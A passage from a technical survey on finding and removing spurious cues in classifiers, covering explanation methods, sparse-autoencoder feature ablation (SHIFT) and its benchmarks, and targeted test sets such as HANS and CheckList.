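Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team told one group about possible spurious cues and did not tell the other. The median ratings were:

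| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who knew about possible cues and saw concept scores rejected the flawed model. Among those who did not know, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the flawed model's median rating to 3, one point below the sound model's, so these explanations may have raised some doubt. Training examples made people equally lukewarm about both models.

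### Why some cues are harder to see

A heatmap shows where the evidence is in an image, but the viewer has to work out what the evidence is. This is easy for a tag because it is a separate object in a part of the image that shouldn't matter, and anyone can describe it, cut it out or paste it elsewhere.

Background blur covers a large area, so even a perfect map would only highlight the background, and the viewer could attribute this to the scenery, the lighting or the colours. Automatic tools have the same difficulty. Adebayo and colleagues tested the first step of a method that cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

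A subtle texture can be even harder to find, because it may lie on the object that the model is supposed to examine. If a laboratory's stain tints all of its tissue samples purple, a model that relies on the tint and one that relies on cell shapes can both produce maps that highlight the tissue. The hospital signature that Zech and colleagues found in X-rays was likewise spread over most of the image. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, object that most work with attribution maps examines images one at a time and assumes that people can see the cue.

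SpRAy can partly avoid this problem by clustering scores from a deeper layer of the network, where colour and shape may occupy separate channels even though they overlap in the picture. People cannot read these scores as a heatmap, but they can check what the images in each cluster have in common.

### How well the clusters hold up

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They used nine datasets from five image tasks, four of which had two versions. Every dataset except the follicle data had 1,000 images for training and validation. In these datasets, the smallest groups, in which the cue pointed to the wrong class, had eight training images and two validation images each. The table shows the follicle data and the more strongly skewed version of each other task. Group accuracy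 is the average over the four combinations of class and cue.

| Task (cue) | Validation accuracy | Test group accuracy | Worst group | Usable clusters | Group accuracy after counterfactual correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% | Yes | 94.5% |
| Smiling (opacity of a watermark) | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% | Yes, with many errors | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% | No | 79.1% |
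| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour tint) | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% | No | 78.7% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% | Yes | 83.9% |

SpRAy produced usable clusters for five of the nine datasets, and nearly perfect ones only for the squares. In the smiling task, the clustering labeled 30 of the unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, and only 20% of those labels were correct. The horse tag had been easier because it was either present or absent, whereas every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied.

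Automatic clustering almost never gave Delzer and Bender usable groups, so they had to draw the clusters by hand in ViRelAy, a program for browsing maps and clusters that *Software for dataset-wide XAI* uses to repeat the horse analysis. They also tried many settings and knew which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue would have found the same clusters.

Some of the clusters that the study counted as failures may have revealed unexpected cues. In the tissue data, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that happened to occur in only one class, and in the hair data it grouped them by background colour. The study counted these clusters as failures because they did not match the planted cue. An auditor would want to know about the bar and the background colour, though nobody tested whether the classifiers relied on either.

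The study then compared five ways of correcting the models, four of which require labels showing which images contain the cue. With the true labels, these four usually improved group accuracy, but errors in SpRAy's labels could undo the benefit. For example, penalising a network for responding to the cue raised group accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 79.8% with true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels.

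The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, had the highest group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and needs no such labels. A generator changes each image just enough to flip the model's decision. If the change makes a watermark bolder but doesn't alter the mouth, a teacher labels the person as still not smiling, and the method adds the image to the training set with that label. Because the viewer sees what changed, the method can also reveal what a cue is, while a heatmap shows only where it is.

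The comparison somewhat favours this method because the teacher in the experiments was a second model trained on balanced data, whereas in practice it would be a human expert. The method also failed on one version of the tissue data, where group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

### Several cues in one dataset

If a cue appears in different places in different images, an average map would blur the pattern. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, keep a separate map for each image and group the maps afterwards. The auditor first names a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, and trains two extra models on data in which the attribute does not predict the label. One predicts the label, as a reference, and the other predicts the attribute.

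For each image, the program divides the attribution map of each model into a grid and ranks the cells. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the rankings from the audited model, the attribute model and the reference model. The program removes from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear fit on $w$ explains, and correlates the remainders:

$$\rho=\text{corr}(r_{u|w},\,r_{v|w}).$$

A high value means the audited model and the attribute model emphasise the same regions, beyond what the task explains. The cells that contribute most to the correlation form a shortcut map.

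In chest X-rays used to detect fluid around the lungs, the shortcut maps for sex mainly highlighted the breast shadow and areas below the lungs. In one group of face images, the classifier got the hair colour wrong in nine of the ten most typical pictures. Nine of the ten showed men and eight showed blond people, and blond men were rare in training. Across five datasets, the 20% of held-out images with the highest predicted risk contained far more than 20% of the errors.

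The evidence that the maps locate the cue is more mixed. Masking the shortcut regions often left accuracy intact, but it narrowed the gap between subgroups in some datasets and widened it in others. Achara and colleagues note that masking also creates unusual images, which can change the result. The method helps an auditor locate a suspected attribute, but it cannot find one that nobody has labelled.

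### Methods that put a name to the cue

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method for sound that produces words instead of maps. The method masks stretches of a recording to find which ones influence the classifier, then silences everything except the most influential tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains. For each of the six, a language model reads the descriptions of 30 clips per class and extracts concepts that recur in that class but not in others. The method keeps concepts supported by at least three of the six models, and a person then reviews the list.

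The team built five datasets in which the target sound always occurred together with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of the resulting classifiers did significantly worse without the second sound, which showed that they had learned the shortcut. The largest drop was for liquids with female speech, where recall (averaged over target and other clips) fell from 0.847 to 0.579. The method produced clear labels for three of the four shortcuts ("laughter", "male speech" and "speaking"). For the fourth, wind behind birdsong, it produced only "continuous sound", though a listener could recognise the wind by going back to the clips.

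Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms. The fifth classifier, trained on dogs with ticking clocks, had not learned to rely on the clocks, and clocks did not appear among its concepts. The planted sounds were also absent from the concepts for five classifiers trained on clean data. This is weaker evidence because the clips explained for those classifiers apparently did not contain the sounds. The team also did not count other odd concepts as false alarms. For a clean applause classifier, the list included "beep" and "explosion", which the team traces to cut-off music and to the noise of the applause itself. A reviewer who did not know that the classifier was clean would have had to investigate both.

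BEE, a method from Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, reads cues from a classifier's weights, so it needs no test images on which the cue misleads the model. It relies on a model such as CLIP, which represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space. The weights for each class start at the vector for the class name and move during training. A captioning program collects phrases that describe the training images, and the method removes those that refer to the classes themselves. It then scores each remaining phrase $c$ for class $k$ by

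$$s_{k}(c)=w_k^\top M(c)-\min_{k'}w_{k'}^\top M(c),$$

where $w_k$ holds the trained weights for class $k$ and $M(c)$ is the vector for the phrase. A high score means that the phrase points towards this class much more than towards some other class.

For the class "fire truck" in ImageNet, one of the cues was "firemen". The team generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl, all of which the classifier recognised, and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. It recognised the bird in only 5.3% of the second set and labelled 93.4% "fire truck", although the pictures showed no truck. Other ImageNet classifiers also did worse with firemen present. A ResNet-50 recognised the peafowl in 30.1% of these pictures, and AlexNet, an older network, in only 4.6%. But BEE can only find cues that occur in its list of phrases, and a caption is unlikely to mention a scanner's noise or a faint tint.

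BEE is also the only one of these methods meant to judge relevance without a person. In SpRAy and the audio method, someone reviews the clusters or concepts at the end. In the method for several cues, a person chooses the attribute at the start, and counterfactual correction depends on the teacher. BEE uses a language model and a dictionary of word relations to remove phrases too closely related to a class. Someone should still check the results, because the cues that BEE listed as spurious included "swimming" for water birds and "troll" and "hate" for offensive online comments.

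## Judging and removing features inside a neural network

Researchers can break a network's internal activity into features, read them one by one, and switch off those unrelated to the task. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) call their version SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The method resembles an expert review of written rules, except that a tool must first extract readable features from the network.

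### Turning internal activity into features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token by a long list of numbers. A single position in that list, a neuron, rarely has a clear meaning, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list $x$ as a sum of directions taken from a much larger set:

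$$x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+\varepsilon(x).$$

Each direction $v_i$ is a feature, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is on this token, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training makes this error small while penalizing activity, much as the LASSO penalizes the weight of a rule, so most features are inactive on any one token. Training needs only ordinary unlabeled text.

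Marks and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M, a research language model with 70 million parameters. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of several points in every layer, using about two billion tokens per autoencoder. The model's activations at each point are a list of 512 numbers, and each autoencoder had 64 times as many features.

To label a feature, a person reads the passages where it is most active and checks which words become more or less likely when the feature is switched off. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. Another was active on words about nursing, such as "RN". Machine-learning researchers gave the features that mattered most to one classifier an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the neurons that mattered most.

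### Finding the features that carry a prediction

Nobody can read tens of thousands of features per autoencoder, so the auditor needs a short list. A feature circuit is the set of features that most influence a particular output, together with the links between them. The influence of a feature is the change in some measure $m$ when its activity is set to zero:

$$\text{IE}=m(x\mid f_i=0)-m(x).$$

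For a classifier, $m$ can be the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. If switching off a feature raises the loss, the feature was helping.

Computing this exactly would take a separate run of the network for every feature. The slope of $m$ gives an estimate for many features at once:

$$\text{IE}\approx\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,(0-f_i).$$

If a feature has an activity of 2 and the slope is −0.3, switching it off should raise the loss by about 0.6. The estimate is poor if the slope changes as the activity falls to zero, so Marks and colleagues used slopes at ten points along the way. They then added up each feature's effects over all the tokens in a text, averaged the totals across texts, and kept the features above a threshold.

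The circuit includes whatever helps the classifier on its training data, whether or not it belongs to the task. SHIFT leaves that decision to a person:

1. Compute the feature circuit behind the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Read each feature in the circuit and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features by setting their activity to zero whenever the classifier runs.
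4. If accuracy on the task has suffered, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still switched off.

### The professors and the nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier could therefore label every text correctly by detecting either profession or gender, and accuracy on a test set selected the same way could not show which one it had learned.

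The linear classifier took Pythia-70M's internal activations as input. Its circuit contained 67 features, many of which simply detected gendered pronouns or names. The team judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant and ablated them, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The published figures also show how the classifier did on two halves of this set. Let $A$ be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, where gender and profession point to the same answer, and $C$ its accuracy on the other two groups, where they conflict. In a conflict, an answer that is right about profession is wrong about gender. Profession accuracy is therefore $(A+C)/2$ and gender accuracy is $(A+1-C)/2$, which gives

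$$A=\text{profession}+\text{gender}-\tfrac12,\qquad C=\text{profession}-\text{gender}+\tfrac12.$$

The last two columns of the table come from these formulas.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Cues agree ($A$) | Cues conflict ($C$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
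| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The original classifier mostly followed gender. SHIFT removed nearly all of that dependence, and after retraining, the classifier predicted profession as accurately as one trained on balanced data. It may still have used gender a little, since it scored four points higher where the gender and profession cues agreed.

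A developer who could test only on male professors and female nurses would have seen the edit reduce accuracy from about 99% to 92.5%, and might well have rejected it. But the classifier trained on balanced data also reaches only 92.4% on these people, so the lost seven points are roughly what the original classifier had gained by using gender.

The comparison in the neuron row favors neurons. The team had planned to judge neurons the same way as features but could make sense of almost none of them, so they used the balanced set's gender labels to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Even with this help, the classifier was right on only about half of the conflicting cases.

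When the team picked 55 features with the same labels, profession accuracy was 88.5%, exactly as with human judgement. (The paper gives a worst-group accuracy of 62.9% for this version, which cannot be right if the four groups are equally large. The two conflicting groups average 84.2%, so if one were at 62.9%, the other would be above 100%, and the same problem arises for the other pair.)

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) repeated the task with less computation, using a single autoencoder of a later type that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features per token. Ablating its gender features raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90%, compared with 88% for sixteen autoencoders of the older type.

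### An automatic score for autoencoders

Reading features takes time, so researchers who want to compare hundreds of autoencoders have automated SHIFT. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, include the result in their set of benchmarks as the spurious correlation removal score:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the property of interest. In the experiment above, SHIFT without retraining would score $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)=0.86$, and ablating neurons would score 0.44.

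In the benchmark, a program selects the features to remove without a person reading them. It trains a second classifier to predict the cue, for example gender, and ablates the features that contribute most to that classifier (20 of them in the main results). This requires texts with gender labels in which gender and profession don't always go together, because otherwise the second classifier could learn profession just as well. An auditor with such texts already knows the cue and could train on balanced data instead. A high score therefore shows that an autoencoder keeps two known properties apart, but not that a person could discover an unknown cue among the features.

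The benchmark also doesn't always remove the property a developer would want removed. In the 2024 experiments, the biased professor-nurse classifier built on Pythia-70M predicted gender more accurately (77%) than profession (72%). The one built on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, was much more accurate on profession (86%) than on gender (64%). When the team trained it in large batches, its gender accuracy stayed below 55%, so they used smaller batches to make it rely on both properties. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how the program chooses which features to ablate. If profession accuracy starts out lower, it ablates gender features. Otherwise, it ablates profession features and measures the gain in gender accuracy.

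The score got worse for most designs as the autoencoder grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a broad feature such as "female" splits into many narrow ones, so that ablating a fixed number of features removes less of the cue. The main exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together. It had an advantage on Gemma-2-2B but not on the smaller Pythia-160M.

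*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) concludes that nobody should use this score to evaluate autoencoders. Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds, ablating ten features each time, and the average was 0.174. Two single scores would have to differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be meaningful. When Chanin compared four similar designs, each trained with three seeds, a different design scored best with each seed.

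More seriously, the score can fall as an autoencoder trains. It fell with 500 features ablated, and with ten it still fell for two of four autoencoders. In the 2024 experiments, scores rose on average, but over 200 million training tokens, compared with Chanin's 1.5 billion. Chanin also tested the score on artificial data with known features, and better autoencoders tended to score lower when many features were ablated.

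These results undermine rankings based on the score, including some used as evidence for new designs. They are less relevant to SHIFT itself, because Marks and colleagues measured their classifier's accuracy directly.

### Whether the features belong to the network

SHIFT assumes that a feature's label describes something the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. On artificial data, three of four leading autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. On real networks, the paper compares fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activity patterns were constrained to random values.

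| Test | Random versions | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a property from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the network's output through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A readable label and a successful edit are therefore weak evidence that training has found the network's own features. SHIFT can work without finding them, as long as the ablated features together encode the cue and little else. An auditor can check this directly with a balanced test set, but without one can rely only on the labels.

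Another check is to train the autoencoder again with a different seed and see whether the same ablation has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this for two networks that process images. Li paired each feature with the one in the second autoencoder whose direction was most similar, ablated each in turn, and compared the changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the network's output. A pair passed if

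$$\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}\le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over a set of images. In other words, the difference between the two changes could be at most half as large as the first change.

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, which suggests that trained features have some property that the scores of Korznikov and colleagues don't measure. But in the worst setting, nearly nine in ten ablations had no close equivalent in the second autoencoder.

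SHIFT would not necessarily fail as often, because it removes dozens of features at once. Two autoencoders might split gender into different features, but removing the whole group could still have the same effect. Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Li, found that groups of directions can recur across seeds even when single features do not. An auditor could check whether this holds for SHIFT by running it with two autoencoders and comparing the edited classifiers.

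*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) offers a partial remedy. An autoencoder uses one direction to detect a feature and another to write it back, and standard training lets the two diverge. Brzozowski and Chung forced the inner product of the two directions to equal one, which made the features more similar across seeds and left almost none permanently inactive. The constraint also raised the spurious correlation removal score on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B it did so only when more than about 110 features were active per token. Given Chanin's audit, the score is weak evidence on either model. The similarity measure compares only directions, which Li showed can mislead. When Li shuffled which inputs activate each feature but left the directions unchanged, none of the resulting pairs passed the ablation test.

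A single feature seldom decides a prediction. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing one selected feature throughout an image lowered the classifier's raw score for the correct class by only 0.098 on average. Suppressing it only where it was most active lowered the score by 0.007. So if an auditor ablates one suspicious feature and sees no change, the model may still rely on the cue that feature represents.

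### What an autoencoder leaves out

In the Pythia-70M experiment, the error term $\varepsilon(x)$ accounted for 1–15% of the variance, depending on the point in the network. The circuit can show that an error term matters, but nobody can interpret the term, so SHIFT does not remove any part of a cue it contains.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, repeated the professor-nurse task with autoencoders cut to an eighth of their features. Even when they used balanced labels to choose which features to ablate, profession accuracy reached only 80.5% and worst-group accuracy 48.6%. After retraining, profession accuracy was 80.0%, and the classifier still predicted gender correctly for 68.8% of people. The autoencoders lacked features for some of the gender information, so ablation couldn't remove all of it, and retraining on the ambiguous data didn't penalize the classifier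 for using the rest.

To fix this, Muhamed and colleagues used five biographies to retrieve eight million tokens of similar text, then continued training the small autoencoders on that text. Profession accuracy rose to 89.6% and worst-group accuracy to 78.8%.

For full-size autoencoders, the paper reports that the same specialised training raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. That gain is probably overstated. The specialised version's profession and gender accuracies (90.2% and 53.4%) imply that it averaged 86.8% on the two conflicting groups, so its worst-group accuracy cannot have been higher than that. The general autoencoders' figures are also identical to those of Marks and colleagues, who used human judgement to pick features. Muhamed and colleagues instead describe picking features with labels and tuning how many to ablate. After retraining, the two versions' worst-group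 accuracies differed by only half a point (89.0% and 89.5%).

An auditor may not notice that an autoencoder lacks the relevant features, because the usual quality measures average over all kinds of text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on 1–10% of a dataset with one trained on all of it, and warns that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

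### Mistakes by the judge

A judge can keep a feature that carries the cue or discard one that the task needs. The 2024 version of the automatic score included a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as an optional judge. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that it often rated features as unrelated to a concept when they were related. After they refined the instructions on 60 hand-labelled examples, the model's agreement with people was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If such a judge misses a feature's connection with nursing, the program removes evidence that the classifier should use.

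Scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81 across autoencoders. That supports leaving the judge out when comparing autoencoders, but it doesn't show that the judge was right about individual features.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method for removing cues that nobody has identified beforehand, but in the original experiment they judged the features themselves and had planted the gender cue. An auditor would not know the cue in advance, so a fairer test would use judges who know only the task. Gender is also easy to recognise in text and to separate from the skills of a professor or a nurse. If the cue were a newspaper's house style, as in the fake news corpus, a judge might see only features for weekday names and the word "said", and have no obvious reason to reject them.

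A model can also use a relevant feature incorrectly. A judge reviewing a pneumonia model would keep a feature for asthma because asthma matters to the outcome, but the judge would still have to check whether the feature raises or lowers the predicted risk.

The evidence for SHIFT comes mainly from linear classifiers on top of small language models, and covers a few pairs of professions and product categories. In every case the researchers had balanced data to measure the result. An auditor can carry out all four steps without any examples of female professors or male nurses, but needs some to check whether the edit worked.

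## Writing test cases on which the right and wrong rules disagree

To check whether SHIFT has removed gender from a classifier, an auditor needs biographies of female professors and male nurses. Ordinary test data often contain too few such cases, or none, so someone has to write them. The auditor names a suspected rule, writes inputs on which that rule gives the wrong answer and the intended rule gives the right one, and checks which answers the model gives. It helps to add similar inputs on which both rules are right, since a model may instead fail the hard cases because it cannot handle that kind of sentence or picture. The method needs no access to a model's weights, so it also works on commercial systems.

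### Shared words and entailment

The best-known test set of this kind is for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". The word-matching rule answers "implies" for both pairs, so a model that uses it gets the second pair wrong.

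The suspicion came from the training data of MNLI, a standard dataset for the task. Of its 392,702 training pairs, 2,158 support the word-matching rule and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model can get them right with another shortcut, which is to label such pairs as contradictions. If the evaluation set has the same proportions, about seven of its 9,815 pairs contradict the word-matching rule. By the disagreement identity, giving up the rule on those pairs alone could change accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points.

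The team therefore generated 30,000 new pairs from templates and called the set HANS. It targets the word-matching rule and two narrower versions of it. Each rule gives the right answer on half of its pairs. The table shows results for BERT, a 2018 Google language model, after training on MNLI.

| Suspected rule: a sentence implies ... | Example where the rule is wrong | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
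|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

BERT's accuracy on the MNLI test set was 84%. Three other designs scored between 1% and 11% on HANS cases where the rules are wrong. Guessing would give 50%, and a model that was merely confused by the sentences should score near that. A wrong rule produces scores far below it. The average over all of HANS would have hidden this, since BERT's average is about 55%.

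The HANS sentences are harder than those in MNLI, but difficulty does not explain the pattern. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right and linguists 97%, and the crowd workers did equally well whether or not the second sentence followed from the first. BERT could also learn the distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to the training data, its accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. Its accuracy on MNLI only went from 84.1% to 84.4%, so a developer watching that score alone would have had little reason to prefer the retrained model.

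HANS scores alone can't show that a model relies on word overlap. In every HANS pair, the second sentence reuses words from the first, so a model that answered "implies" for all short, simple sentences would get the same scores as one that relied on overlap. Ruling out that explanation requires testing the model on pairs with little overlap, or editing pairs to reduce it.

The retrained model had partly learned the templates. In a further experiment, the team left some templates out of the added data, including those for passives that imply the second sentence, but kept those for passives that do not. BERT then got 0% of the omitted passives right, probably because it had learned another wrong rule, that a passive never implies the second sentence. On an independent set of sentences comparing two things, where the second sentence does not follow from the first, the added data raised accuracy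 from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT trained on more text, averages 74.5% on HANS after ordinary training on MNLI, compared with 52.4% for BERT. The improvement is uneven. On cases where the rules are wrong, RoBERTa gets 81% right for word matching, but only 30% for unbroken stretches and 41% for phrases and clauses. Both models are old and tiny by present standards, and their failures don't indicate how well the leading models can handle such sentences.

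### One hundred copies of BERT

The original HANS result for BERT came from a single trained network. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies on MNLI. Each started from the same pretrained network, and the copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On the MNLI evaluation set they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On HANS they came apart:

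| Pair (the second sentence does not follow) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 14% | 41% | 70% |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |

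An auditor who tested only one copy on swapped subjects and objects could have reported anything from total failure to modest success, depending on the copy. Training on MNLI leaves this behaviour underspecified. But all 100 copies failed on the passives.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports, from work by Juneja and colleagues, that the copies that handle the word-matching cases fairly well and the copies that fail lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. More training on the same data would probably not move a copy from one region to the other. The paper also describes the failing copies' strategy as close to ignoring word order.

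### A checklist of tests

HANS tests three rules in one task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing and intended for developers to use on any language task. CheckList organizes tests in a grid. The rows are abilities the task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and the columns are three types of test. The last column of the table gives failure rates for Google's commercial sentiment service in late 2019.

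| Test type | What it checks | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple cases with a known answer | "I didn't love the food" should be negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | A change that should not matter | Swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should leave the prediction alone | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | A change with a known effect | Adding "You are lame" should not make the sentiment more positive | 34.6% |

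Testers write many cases at once with templates. For the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", a program fills each slot from a list and produces every combination. Invariance and directional tests can also start from real, unlabeled text, because they compare two predictions with each other. An invariance test fails only if the predicted label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1, so that small changes aren't counted as failures.

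The negation tests show that held-out accuracy can mislead even when it is measured only on reviews that contain a negation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews, and it correctly classified 91.5% of such reviews in the held-out set, but it failed 84.8% of test cases like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The held-out reviews usually contain other clues to the writer's opinion, which is presumably how BERT got them right. RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of the same test cases, although its accuracy on the held-out reviews with a negation was just slightly higher than BERT's, at 93.9%.

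Templates can also isolate a social stereotype. The team gave a question-answering model texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. It wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the names were swapped, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. The bias was reversed for secretaries. The grammar is the same in every version, so difficulty with negation alone cannot explain the difference.

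The grid helped people think of tests. Eighteen practitioners had two hours to find faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. Those working without help found an average of 2.2 faults worth fixing, those with a list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. The Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment service spent about five hours with the method and found many faults they had not known about, although customers had been using the product and reporting problems for years.

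Passing a test is weaker evidence about a model than failing it. The commercial services rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral every time, but Ribeiro and colleagues comment that this shows only that the services are not unfair enough to fail such a simple test, not that they are fair.

### Hiding objects in photographs

For images, an auditor can sort existing photographs by whether they contain the suspected cue, or edit the cue out. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, did both with a network trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined the objects. The network detected tennis rackets in 86.6% of the racket photographs that also showed a person and in 41.2% of those that did not. Most racket photographs in COCO include people, so the overall detection rate is closer to the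 higher figure. If only half did, the network would detect rackets in $(86.6+41.2)/2=63.9\%$ of them.

That comparison uses untouched photographs, but they may differ in more than whether a person is present. A racket lying alone in a cluttered room, for example, could be harder to spot because of the clutter. The team therefore selected photographs showing both a person and a racket, and hid only the person. The network's answer changed 63% of the time. This second test keeps the racket the same but adds something artificial to the picture, such as a grey box, which may itself affect the network's answer. Since the two tests have different weaknesses, their agreement is fairly strong evidence.

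The same photographs show that explanation maps can mislead. For one of them, a map of influential pixels suggested that the network was not relying on the player. But the network no longer detected the racket when the team removed the player, and it still reported a racket when they removed the racket instead.

Because the objects are outlined, a program can repeat the hiding test for all pairs of object types and sort the results, so the auditor does not have to suspect people and rackets beforehand. Plumb and colleagues also found cues that count against an object, such as a cat that made the network less likely to report a tie. A person still has to decide which strong pairs are spurious, and the search covers only objects that someone has outlined.

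### Rules inferred from the training data

The tests so far start from a rule that the model should not follow. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?*, start from rules that it should follow, and take them from the training data. Their system, SQRL, looks for bounds $a$ and $b$ on some measurable property $\phi$ such that

$$P(a\le\phi(X)\le b)=1-\delta.$$

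The user specifies which properties and kinds of object to combine, and sets $\delta$. The program lists all the combinations and, if $\delta$ is 0.02, computes the bounds that hold for 98% of the training cases. It discards any rule whose bounds differ on a validation set, then counts how often a model's predictions break the remaining rules. From one collection of street scenes, it derived the rule that the aspect ratio of a box around a car lies between 0.07 and 2.77. The motivating example is a leading street-scene model that had drawn a "car" across the entire width of the picture.

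Across five tasks, SQRL produced between 35 and about 300,000 rules per dataset and found between 578 and about 158,000 violations. Adjusting some of a model's parameters at test time to reduce violations removed up to 68.7% of them and improved performance by up to 32% in relative terms.

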